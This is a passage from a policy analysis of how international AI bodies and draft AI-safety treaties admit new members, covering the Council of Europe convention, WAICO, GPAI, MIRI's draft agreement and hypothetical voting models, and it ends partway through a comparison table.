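Members can design a body in which no government has a veto at any stage of admission, but a government that loses the vote can still withhold its money or leave. This happened when UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine. A state outside the UN can join UNESCO if its Executive Board recommends it and two-thirds of its General Conference agree, and no member can veto either step. In October 2011 the conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American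 law forbade funding a UN agency that admitted Palestine, so the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, stopped paying at once. It left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023, and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026, citing Palestine's membership among its reasons.

UNESCO could carry on without the United States, though with far less money. A similar departure would do more damage to an AI agreement, because its reach depends on a few members. In the earlier hypothetical, states A and B accounted for 50% and 25% of frontier development and the newcomer C for 20%. If the members admitted C over A's objection and A left, the agreement's reach would drop from 75% to 45%.

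## How AI bodies admit members in 2026

No AI treaty has both the United States and China as signatories, so no AI body has yet lost one frontier state by admitting another. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and China has ratified the agreement that founds WAICO, the organisation it launched in Shanghai. Neither treaty was in force in early November 2026. Both countries belong to the UN and the G20, but membership there commits them to almost nothing on AI.

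### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and eleven other states that helped draft the convention can sign and ratify it without anyone's consent. The Council of Europe (2025) lists the eleven as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

By late October 2026, 21 of these 58 had signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They were the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members (including Britain, Norway and Ukraine) and five of the outside drafters (the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay). That is 36% of those eligible, but the figure understates the support because the EU signed as a single body, so none of its 27 members has signed separately. If the EU's signature counts for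 all of them, the convention has the backing of 47 of the 57 eligible states.

Ratification has gone more slowly. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, during a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a state, and no state had ratified when Magliveras noted this in August.

Article 30 of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Council of the European Union, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Once both conditions are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Only the EU had ratified by 23 October, so the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

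Even if every signatory ratified, the convention would not cover much frontier development. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt work that protects their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and test it internally for months before most of the convention applied.

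Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies in general or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU relies on its own AI Act. The choice makes it easier for a government that opposes binding rules on its companies to sign. This dilution at the drafting stage probably extended the convention's reach somewhat.

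### What Article 31 would mean for China

China did not help draft the convention, so it can join only by invitation under Article 31, and nobody can issue an invitation until the convention is in force. Once it is, China's foreign minister would normally write to the Council of Europe's secretary general to request one. The secretariat would consult all 46 member states, including those that had not ratified, and any parties from outside the Council. A working group on legal cooperation would examine the request and pass it to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments.

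Every party would have to consent to inviting China. The Committee would also have to approve the invitation by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members, and every party with a seat on the Committee would have to vote in favour. A European party could therefore object twice, but Japan or the United States, as parties outside the Council, could object only once. Once invited, China would have five years to join.

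A signatory gets a veto only if it ratifies. The United States signed the convention on the first day, but unless it ratifies, it cannot formally stop China from joining. If each party has a 98% chance of accepting an applicant, as assumed in earlier examples, the applicant would get through about 90% of the time with five parties and 65% of the time if all 21 signatories ratified.

The EU's single ratification makes admission easier because its 27 member governments share one consent. If all the other eligible states ratified too, there would be 31 parties and a 53% chance of admission. If the 27 also ratified separately, there would be 58 parties and a 31% chance.

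China's real odds are much lower than any of these because some likely parties have disputes with it. China used export controls to punish Japan for remarks about Taiwan. Ukraine has kept Belarus from getting a vote in the Antarctic system because Belarus supports Russia's war, and it might object to China, Russia's largest trading partner, for similar reasons. Objectors could also cite the convention's preamble, which offers cooperation to states that "share the same values" and opposes the use of AI for repressive surveillance. An objection on those grounds would be much closer to the body's purpose than Hungary's objection to Romania over a school.

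China may not want to join anyway, since it would have to take measures to protect democratic processes. Article 31 could make more difference to South Korea, India, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Any of them might have a frontier company within a few years, and each would need the parties' unanimous consent to join. Japan and Canada don't need consent because they took part in the negotiations. This rule resembles the NPT's cutoff date, except that the parties can admit a latecomer if they all agree.

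Russia also needs an invitation, because it lost its eligibility when the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022. Article 23 allows the parties to restrict the participation of a state that is expelled after ratifying.

The parties could not easily replace the unanimity requirement, because under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only when all of them have accepted it. Extending the convention to models still in development would require the same unanimous acceptance. But the preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so willing parties could negotiate a stricter agreement among themselves. Leaving is far simpler than joining, since a party that gives notice is out within about four months.

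### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

WAICO's founders joined without a vote. Twenty-nine states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and one more state had joined by November.

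Under the agreement, the Council approves applications for membership, but no Council existed in July. Some accounts nevertheless describe the eight later states as acceding. Magliveras notes that the original 29 signed at the Chinese government's invitation. So far, then, the only check on entry has been China's choice of whom to invite.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the World AI Cooperation Agreement on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 founders to do so. The agreement will enter into force under Article 15 after two more ratifications, and the first three states to ratify will cast the first votes on outside applicants.

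If all three attend and fail to reach consensus, two votes can pass a decision. China could then admit an applicant with one other member's support, and the other two could admit one over China's objection. The quorum and the number of votes needed will rise as more founders ratify. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20 and 14 votes could pass a decision, one more than the 13 Magliveras calculates.

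WAICO's Council may grant observer status to any non-member state, including one that was refused membership or did not want to join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows standard-setting in China. A member that withdraws under Article 17 must still pay what it owes.

The WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI. According to Magliveras, its aims include wider access to the technology, common standards and a joint response to AI risks. The functions listed in Article 3 include matching members that need AI products with members that supply them, but not limiting or inspecting frontier development. WAICO could admit every state without restricting any training runs, unless the Council later adopted binding rules, which Magliveras thinks it might try to do.

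WAICO members can also belong to Western bodies. Of the first 37 signatories, Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention, and Brazil and Indonesia are candidates to join the OECD.

### Open entry when one member is far ahead

On paper, China has one of 38 votes and no veto. To block a measure, it would need 12 other members to vote with it if everyone attended, or eight if only the minimum of 26 did. Thirteen members could also prevent the Council from deciding anything by staying away. On this reading, open entry works against the leading member, since each new state reduces its share of the votes.

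But the members do not depend on one another equally. SESEC notes that most of them have limited technological capabilities, and they joined partly for training, equipment and access to models that China is best placed to supply. WAICO's reach would hardly change if Lesotho or Dominica left, but it would almost disappear if China did. A member that hoped for a Chinese-built data centre might hesitate to oppose China on a technical standard, even though all 38 members have equal votes.

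Money could strengthen the effect. Under Article 9, the Council will set annual contributions with reference to the Universal Postal Union, the UN postal agency, which has ten contribution classes and a lower one for the least developed countries. China will presumably pay in a high class. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes.

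Whether this amounts to capture depends on the body's purpose. If China used its lead to spread AI to poorer countries, it would be serving WAICO's stated purpose, and members that adopted Chinese standards in return might consider that fair. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be pluralism or the adoption of Chinese standards by default. The same arrangement would be worse in a body meant to restrain frontier development. China would be its host, main supplier and only frontier member, and the members voting on China's compliance would be those that relied on China most.

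Such open entry can also discourage a second frontier state from joining. If the United States joined, it would have one of 39 votes. None of the first 37 signatories belongs to NATO, and many buy Chinese technology. The United States could therefore expect to lose most contested votes, and it would have no veto. The same would be true of China in a body made up of the United States and its allies.

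Admitting many states early has one advantage. Barberà and colleagues' model suggests admitting likely future entrants before anyone with a reason to object gets a vote. If a WAICO member such as Brazil or Indonesia later produces a frontier company, the agreement would cover a new frontier state without an admission vote, though the other members would have few demands to make of that state.

### The OECD's partnership and the safety institutes

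The bodies that include the United States but not China are looser. Fifteen founders, including the EU, launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on AI policy. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work. The combined partnership took in all 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

A country can belong to GPAI without passing the OECD's unanimous vote on membership. India, which has never applied to the OECD, was a founding member of GPAI. GPAI's members decide whom else to accept, and they expect newcomers to support the OECD's 2019 *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of non-binding principles. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

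States outside the partnership can adhere to the recommendation, as Egypt has. China accepted much of the same text when the G20 adopted principles drawn from it in June 2019. The OECD's ideas have spread beyond its members, but the principles commit a government to so little that its adherence reveals almost nothing about how its companies train models.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024, focuses more on the technical side of AI safety. Its members are government bodies that test advanced models or plan to. The founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Australia and Kenya had not yet set up institutes, so having one was not a firm requirement for joining.

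The network rests on a joint statement, not a treaty, so no government has a legal right to join and the founders can choose who does. Selective membership is easier to defend here than in a political forum, because testers who compare ways to break a model's safeguards exchange the kind of information that Russia reportedly collected through the export-control clubs. The drawback is that China is absent. It set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, and the two sides have no shared body where their testers routinely compare methods. Kenya is a founder of both the network and WAICO, but it has no frontier models to test.

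### Texts that anyone, or nobody, may sign

Political declarations have no admission rule, so the host's invitations often determine who can sign. In November 2023 the British government invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park over the objections of some British politicians, which allowed China to join the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Because declarations do not require consensus, the refusals reduced the statement's reach but could not block it, and France published it without them.

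The call that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 also lets a government sign without asking the others, so nothing in its text keeps a frontier state out. Its gap in membership is larger, however, because neither the United States nor China had signed it. The obstacle is that a frontier state would gain nothing by signing that it does not already get from the restraint of others.

An accord on AI technology and supply chains, which nine governments concluded in November 2026, differs in that members can withhold its benefits, secure supplies of chips and equipment, from outsiders. Other governments therefore have a reason to want to join. But the accord has no procedure for admitting a tenth government, which would have to persuade the nine, and each might ask for something in return. Members may also hesitate to admit others if they have to share scarce supplies, as in what Roberts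 calls a contractionist club.

The British government wants both frontier states, the United States and China, in the same agreement. It announced on 30 November 2026 that it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including disclosure of risks and independent checks. The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It includes both frontier states and most of the countries that might reach the frontier next, among them Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India, but not Singapore, Israel or the United Arab Emirates.

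The G20 has no charter governing membership. Its leaders admitted the African Union by consensus in September 2023, within a few months of the proposal gaining wide support. The lack of written rules also meant that the other members had no procedure for overruling the United States when it said in December 2025 that it would not invite South Africa to meetings during the American presidency in 2026.

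For the compact, the decision rule matters more than the admission rule, because every important state is already a member and each can refuse the text. If a member objects, British negotiators could weaken the compact until all 21 members accept it, as the NPT's parties tried to do with their 2026 document, or open it to willing states after the summit. Losing Argentina or Turkey that way would barely reduce the compact's reach. If the United States or China refused, the result would be another partial club, similar in reach to existing ones.

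### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI whose membership no single state can block. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, not delegates. The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality, so experts from the United States and China together can hold at most four seats.

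The Assembly appointed the panel's first 40 members by a large majority on 12 February 2026, despite strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The vote went ahead because the panel needs little from the American government. It assesses published evidence and has no power to inspect. An inspectorate that needed access to American data centres could not have started work if the United States had objected in the same way.

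The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026, admits every UN member. Magliveras doubts that either body can lead to binding rules and sees no UN talks on a treaty to regulate AI. He also says WAICO might influence the dialogue by presenting rules its members had already agreed on. A group of 38 states would carry some weight in a body of 193, regardless of its share of frontier AI development.

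### Comparing the bodies by reach

A hypothetical example shows how an agreement's reach can differ from its number of members. Suppose American companies account for 70% of frontier development, Chinese companies for 20%, EU companies for 4%, British companies for 3% and companies elsewhere for the remaining 3%. If the Council of Europe convention took effect with the EU, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Albania, it would cover little more than 4% of frontier development. If all 21 signatories ratified it, it would cover at least 77%, including the 70% from the United States.

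WAICO's reach on this measure would be a little over 20%, though SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members make up nearly half of the world's territory and population.

| Body or text | Who must agree before a newcomer joins | United States | China | Reach with these shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody, for the 58 eligible signatories; every party, for other states | Signed, not ratified | Needs an invitation | At least 77% if all signatories ratify |
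| WAICO | Council, by consensus or failing that two-thirds | Outside | Ratified | A little over 20% if all founders ratify |
| GPAI | Existing members | Member | Outside | At least 77% |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Existing members, with no treaty rule | Founder | Outside | At least 77% |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Nobody | Not signed | Not signed | At most 10% |
| G20 | All members, by practice | Member | Member | At least 97% |
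| UN dialogue | Open to every UN member | Member | Member | Almost 100% |

The bodies with the greatest reach place the lightest obligations on their members. Admission rules only partly explain this pattern. The United States could apply to WAICO once the agreement is in force, and China could sign the Finnish-Norwegian call at any time. No admission vote has yet kept either country out of an AI body, because their governments have been reluctant to join the ones they are missing from and have not sought to enter them.

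The rules would affect a third frontier state sooner, and their effect would vary considerably depending on which state it was. Japan could ratify the Council of Europe convention without consulting anyone. South Korea would need the consent of every party, although it already belongs to the OECD and, like many of the parties, to the network of safety institutes. India would also need every party's consent to join the convention, but it could join WAICO with two-thirds of the votes even if Pakistan, a founding member, objected.

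## What draft AI safety agreements say about who may join

Researchers have also drafted agreements that would restrict frontier AI development much more tightly than any AI body governments have set up so far does. The fullest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, most with a commentary. They limit the AI chips an owner may keep without supervision to the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, but none deals with how a state joins later.

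### Two governments with a veto each

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than developers were using for near-frontier models in August 2025, and requires advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. All the parties form a coalition. Its Executive Council "initially consists of" the United States and China, and appoints the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, whose specialists track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits.

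| Matter | Who decides under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| General policy and budget | The Council by consensus; without it, nothing changes |
| Changes to the training limits | The Technical Body, subject to a veto by either Council member; the director-general can make urgent changes alone, but only for thirty days |
| A training run between the two limits | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom may refuse |
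| Inspection of a suspected site at short notice | The Council by consensus |
| Transfer of machines for making AI chips, even between parties | The Council by consensus |
| Amendments | The Council by consensus; other parties may only recommend them |
| Withdrawal | Any party, with twelve months' notice |
| Accession or expulsion of a state | No provision |

Scher and colleagues give only the United States and China a veto so that the coalition can change its rules quickly. But either government can still block a change, and the limits on training would weaken if nobody updated them. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. The draft bans much of the research behind this trend. If the trend continued anyway and the limit stayed at 10^24 operations for two years, developers could then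 train models that would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations when the agreement was signed, more than twice what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The director-general could lower the limit in an emergency, but the old one would return after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved the change.

The MIRI draft takes its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Wasil and colleagues explain that under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council (31 members) vote to stop it. Under the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if both the United States and China agree, so either could keep inspectors away from its own suspected sites. The Council also rules on violations, and if it does so by consensus, neither country could be found at fault without its own agreement. To compensate, the draft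 lets both governments run their own verification using satellites and other intelligence, and gives them everything the Technical Body learns, a right other parties do not have.

Amendments take effect once the Council agrees on them. According to the commentary, major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article itself requires only that the Council send the other parties an explanation. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

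### Joining a treaty that has no accession clause

General treaty law would partly fill the gap. Under Article 15 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accede if the treaty allows it, if the negotiating states can be shown to have agreed to allow it, or if all the parties agree to it later. Scher and colleagues aim for global participation, so a newcomer could argue that the negotiators meant to let it in. If that argument failed, every party would have a veto on the newcomer's admission, even though the treaty is meant to concentrate control in two governments.

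Exclusion would also harm a state more than it does under most treaties. Only parties may own or make AI chips in quantities that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and they would normally refuse to sell such chips to non-parties. Article XII also lets a party attack facilities, as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that they are developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these attacks as narrow, targeted cyber and military operations. The commentary presents access to chips as a reward for joining, but a state that is refused admission cannot receive it. If India were a party with a veto on admission, it could stop Pakistan from buying AI chips by vetoing its accession.

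Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would oppose its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan become, in effect, an adherent by declaring itself bound and accepting inspections, as it does for the NPT. However, Article I reserves the right to make AI chips for parties, so read literally it would forbid Taiwan to make them. The text would need an exception for adherents.

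### Certification in place of a vote

Other proposals would replace the admission vote with a test. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions whose governments regulate AI to an agreed standard. Participating states would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. A government that wanted this trade would have to meet the standard but would not need an invitation.

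Belfield proposes a similar condition in two linked agreements. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write safety standards and monitor individual companies and data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, the parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to comply with those standards. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part for this to work. Many steps in the production of these chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

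Someone must still decide whether a state has passed certification. Belfield does not specify who would decide, or by what vote. The Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that Trager and colleagues use as a model, decides by consensus which countries to list as deficient. If an AI body also decided by consensus, any member could block a state's certification, because every applicant would start uncertified.

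China would have particular reason to distrust the test. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of US-Chinese antagonism, Chinese anger about chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China could in principle regain access to advanced chips by complying, but it would have to accept monitoring by a body in which it had no vote. Belfield responds that current export controls give China no way to regain that access.

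### Who should be in at the start

An agreement's compute limits affect how many states it needs. Belfield's measures start at 10^26 operations, and he expects international rules to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, so a club of their home states could cover nearly everything that matters. The MIRI draft bans training runs as small as 10^24 operations. According to the draft, 100 H100 chips, worth about $3 million in 2025, could complete such a run in 117 days. Almost any government could afford that, so a small club could not enforce the ban without the cooperation of most other states.

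Belfield would begin with American allies, mainly because they trust one another more. Members would have to open data centres to outsiders and share what they learn about dangerous models, which is easier among governments that already exchange secrets. He also proposes that the allies and leading Western companies train frontier models together. He cites the F-35 fighter programme as a precedent. It sorted its partner countries into three tiers, partly by how much they paid. He ranks this partnership above purely private or national projects on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but below both on feasibility.

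Clubs can also expand. Natorski finds that AI frameworks whose membership depended on economic status were fairly open to like-minded outsiders who wanted to adopt their commitments, while regional frameworks mostly limited their commitments to members. On that evidence, an economic club like the OECD would be a better starting point for an agreement meant to expand than a regional alliance like NATO.

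China could keep developing frontier AI outside an agreement limited to American allies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, even though American chip controls date from October 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development and China did not, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Allies could still agree on common tests and security standards without China, but they could not hold back development for long.

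A coalition could also start without the United States or China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that members use trade restrictions to press other countries, including the superpowers, to accept verification like that in the MIRI draft. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, makes the milder case that middle powers should form partnerships around their complementary strengths. A coalition of middle powers would begin with almost no reach. It could stop frontier development only if the United States and China valued trade with its members more than their lead in AI.

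Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because a halt cannot work without both. They expect the two to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where that is not enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require trust. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign, which makes 33 signatories and leaves out Japan, South Korea and India.

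However, an agreement between two powers ends when either one leaves, even for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Wasil and colleagues cite the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later because of Western support for Ukraine. The last of the treaties has since expired. A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt an AI agreement in a similar way.

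The US and Chinese governments are not close to such a deal. Fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But each country sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The summit ended with a two-month extension of a trade truce (Yang, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, 2026) but no AI treaty.

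Opening an agreement to every state from the start would avoid most later disputes over admission, because a future frontier state could join before anyone had a reason to object. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the new body, describes China's approach as a bet that many governments prefer an organisation that does not judge what kind of state they are. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that would ban training above a fixed limit, borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which any state can join.

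Wasil and colleagues favour combining global representation with permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons comes close to this. It has 193 members, and its elected council must include, from each region, some of the states with the most advanced chemical industries. The council takes most decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no member has a veto. Russia has lost its council seat in an election, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights after it kept using chemical weapons.

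The main risk of an open treaty is that the states whose participation matters most will ignore it. Finke counts 95 signatories to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons. Offering the United States and China extra votes might persuade them to join an AI treaty, but other governments would then have to accept a lower status, which India refused to do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

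The proposals disagree mainly about who should hold a veto while membership grows, and less about who should eventually belong. Scher and colleagues propose starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration and confidential exchanges about the riskiest AI systems. Other countries would then make voluntary disclosures in the same format before anyone negotiated binding limits. Belfield's plan starts with a partnership among allies but also ends with agreements with adversaries. The United States and China would write the rules under the first plan, and the United States and its allies would write them under the second. Under either plan, states that joined later would find the rules hard to change.

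### A state that catches up after signature

None of these proposals treats a new frontier state in quite the same way.

| Proposal | If the state is already a member | If it is still outside |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | It keeps to the common limits and gets a Council seat only if the United States and China both agree | It cannot buy AI chips from members and faces sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
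| Finke | It keeps to the limit and has a say in when to relax it | Signatories press it to join, and any of them may cite its progress as a reason to leave |
| Belfield | It can import advanced chips as long as it meets the agency's standards | It cannot import advanced chips until it does |
| Trager and colleagues | It keeps its certificate as long as its regulation meets the standard | It loses access to members' markets for goods made with AI |
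| Wasil and colleagues | It could gain a permanent seat or extra votes, if members recognise it as a leader | No specific provision |

South Korea's position would vary a great deal from draft to draft. Belfield counts it among the American allies and would make it a founder of his partnership. Finke's agreement would start without it. As an ordinary party to the MIRI draft, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for every training run above 10^22 operations, even though its companies compete with companies in both countries. The Council could invite it to debates and share sensitive information with it, but South Korea would have no vote.

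Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand to include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Under Article XIV, changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so the United States and China could each refuse a new member. Both would have reason to hesitate, because the new member would gain a veto over every later decision. If South Korea joined, it would not get its own inspectors at other countries' training sites, because Article IV names the United States and China instead of referring to Council members. It would still have to help pay the budget, which Council members fund.

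The export bans in several proposals would have little effect on a frontier state that made its own chips, and Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging chip supply chain. Belfield argues that stockpiled chips would not help a state for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

### What a right of exit does to a veto

A veto lets a founder block changes it dislikes, but it cannot force the other founders to stay, so its strength depends on how much they would lose by leaving. Suppose the United States wants to raise a limit and China refuses. If the United States would lose 10 points under the existing limit and 4 by leaving, its threat to leave is believable, and China has to give way or lose the agreement. If the United States would lose 15 by leaving, China's veto holds.

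A state whose departure would sharply cut the agreement's reach, as A's did in the earlier example, can also use its right to leave as a veto, because the other members would usually give way to it. Removing the formal veto would mainly weaken members whose departure would have little effect on its reach.

Finke would allow any signatory to withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. He has in mind a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, that buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty; about 28% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have a notice period of four months or less.

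A veto on admission would be especially dangerous combined with this withdrawal clause. If one signatory kept South Korea out and a South Korean company then approached the frontier, every other signatory would have grounds to leave. Finke would omit the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, so wide membership would remove much of the need for it. Even without the clause, he thinks signatories might be able to leave if an outside state reached the frontier. That could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which the Vienna Convention accepts in narrow cases as a ground for ending or leaving a treaty.

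The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. A departing state must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, and it can still face attack if it tries to build superintelligence. These terms would come close to preventing a small country from leaving. But the United States or China would apparently keep its Council seat during the notice period and could block the arrangements for taking control of its own chips.

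Hardware could make a founder's exit harder. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the American and Chinese governments permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, but do not include them in their draft. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after all the parties had approved it cryptographically, and compares this to distributing a veto. Each state admitted to such a system would gain the power to block the other members' largest training runs, which would probably make the founders more reluctant to admit anyone.

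The effect of a veto also depends on how long an agreement lasts. The MIRI draft has no end date, so a government could keep the limits in place by refusing every change. Finke's agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If an extension needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would let the limits lapse. With 33 signatories, each 98% likely to agree, the chance of an extension would be about 51%.

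The NPT avoided this danger in 1995 because a majority was enough to extend it. Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could decide on the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely. He does not discuss how a state that reached the frontier later would get into that group.

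## Candidate rules tested on four cases

The draft agreements don't specify how members would vote on a newcomer, so this section uses a small worked example to compare admission rules. The analysis is original, and its states, votes and shares of frontier development are hypothetical. It shows how each rule would work in difficult cases but doesn't estimate how likely those cases are.

### How two members can take over a body of twelve

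Suppose twelve states sign an agreement and take ordinary decisions, such as changing a training limit, by a two-thirds vote of all members. Two of the states form a bloc and start bringing in friendly states, which always vote with them.

| Friends admitted | Bloc's votes | Needed to block a decision | Needed for a simple majority | Needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 12 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
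| 4 | 6 of 16 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 9 | 11 of 21 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 18 | 20 of 30 | 11 | 16 | 20 |

After four admissions the bloc can block any ordinary decision. After nine it has a simple majority, and after eighteen it can pass any decision it wants, even if all ten other founders vote against it.

The ten can prevent this only if they have a say on admissions. If admission also takes a two-thirds vote, the bloc needs six of them to bring in its first friend. But each friend adds a vote, so the bloc needs only five of the ten for its fourth friend, four for its seventh and one for its sixteenth. Once the bloc has six votes out of sixteen, it can also keep out states friendly to the ten, who can then no longer recruit allies to restore the balance. The best time for the ten to refuse is therefore at the start, even though one more member looks harmless then.

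With thirty founders instead of twelve, the same two members would need thirteen allies to join before they could block a decision. Founders who start with a small group to keep their rules strict therefore need a strict admission rule more than a larger group would.

### Five rules and four cases

Two of the twelve founders are frontier states: A, with 50% of frontier development, and B, with 25%. The agreement's reach is therefore 75%. A third frontier state, C, accounts for another 20% but is still outside. Three of the other founders are close allies of A, and one is a close ally of B. B and its ally form the bloc. Of the remaining six founders, five want a broad membership and one is cautious about enlargement.

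The published criteria require a state to write the training limit into its law and open its large data centres to inspectors before it joins. The five admission rules are:

- Open accession, as in the NPT. Any state joins by signing, and inspections start afterwards.
- Criteria plus unanimity, much like the OECD's rule. All twelve members must vote in favour.
- Criteria plus two-thirds, the share that the WTO's rules require on paper. Eight members must vote in favour.
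- Criteria plus a double majority, borrowed from the Montreal Protocol. More than half of all members and more than half of the frontier states must vote in favour.
- Automatic entry, which resembles the certification schemes that Trager and Belfield propose. A state joins once inspectors confirm that it meets the criteria, unless two-thirds of the members object.

When members vote on an applicant, they also judge whether it meets the criteria, so the same majority can waive a criterion, as UN members in effect did in 1955. Under automatic entry, only the inspectors judge whether an applicant meets the criteria.

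| Case | Votes for and against | Frontier states | Meets the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is an ally of B | 8–4 | A against, B for | Yes |
| C, allied with neither A nor B, refuses inspection | 8–4 for admitting it anyway | A against, B for | No |
| Six non-frontier states friendly to B apply together | 7–5 | A against, B for | Yes |
| B has broken the training limit and votes against every newcomer, including C | 10–2 | A for, B against | Yes |

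In the results below, "uninspected" and "without B" show what the agreement actually covers when a member escapes its rules. "Capture" means that the bloc gains enough votes to block decisions.

| Rule | B's ally | C refuses inspection | Six apply together | B blocks newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession | Joins; reach 95% | Joins uninspected; 95% on paper, 75% in practice | All join; 75%; capture | Joins; 95%, or 70% without B |
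| Criteria plus unanimity | Stays out; 75% | Stays out; 75% | Stay out; 75% | Stays out; 75%, or 50% without B |
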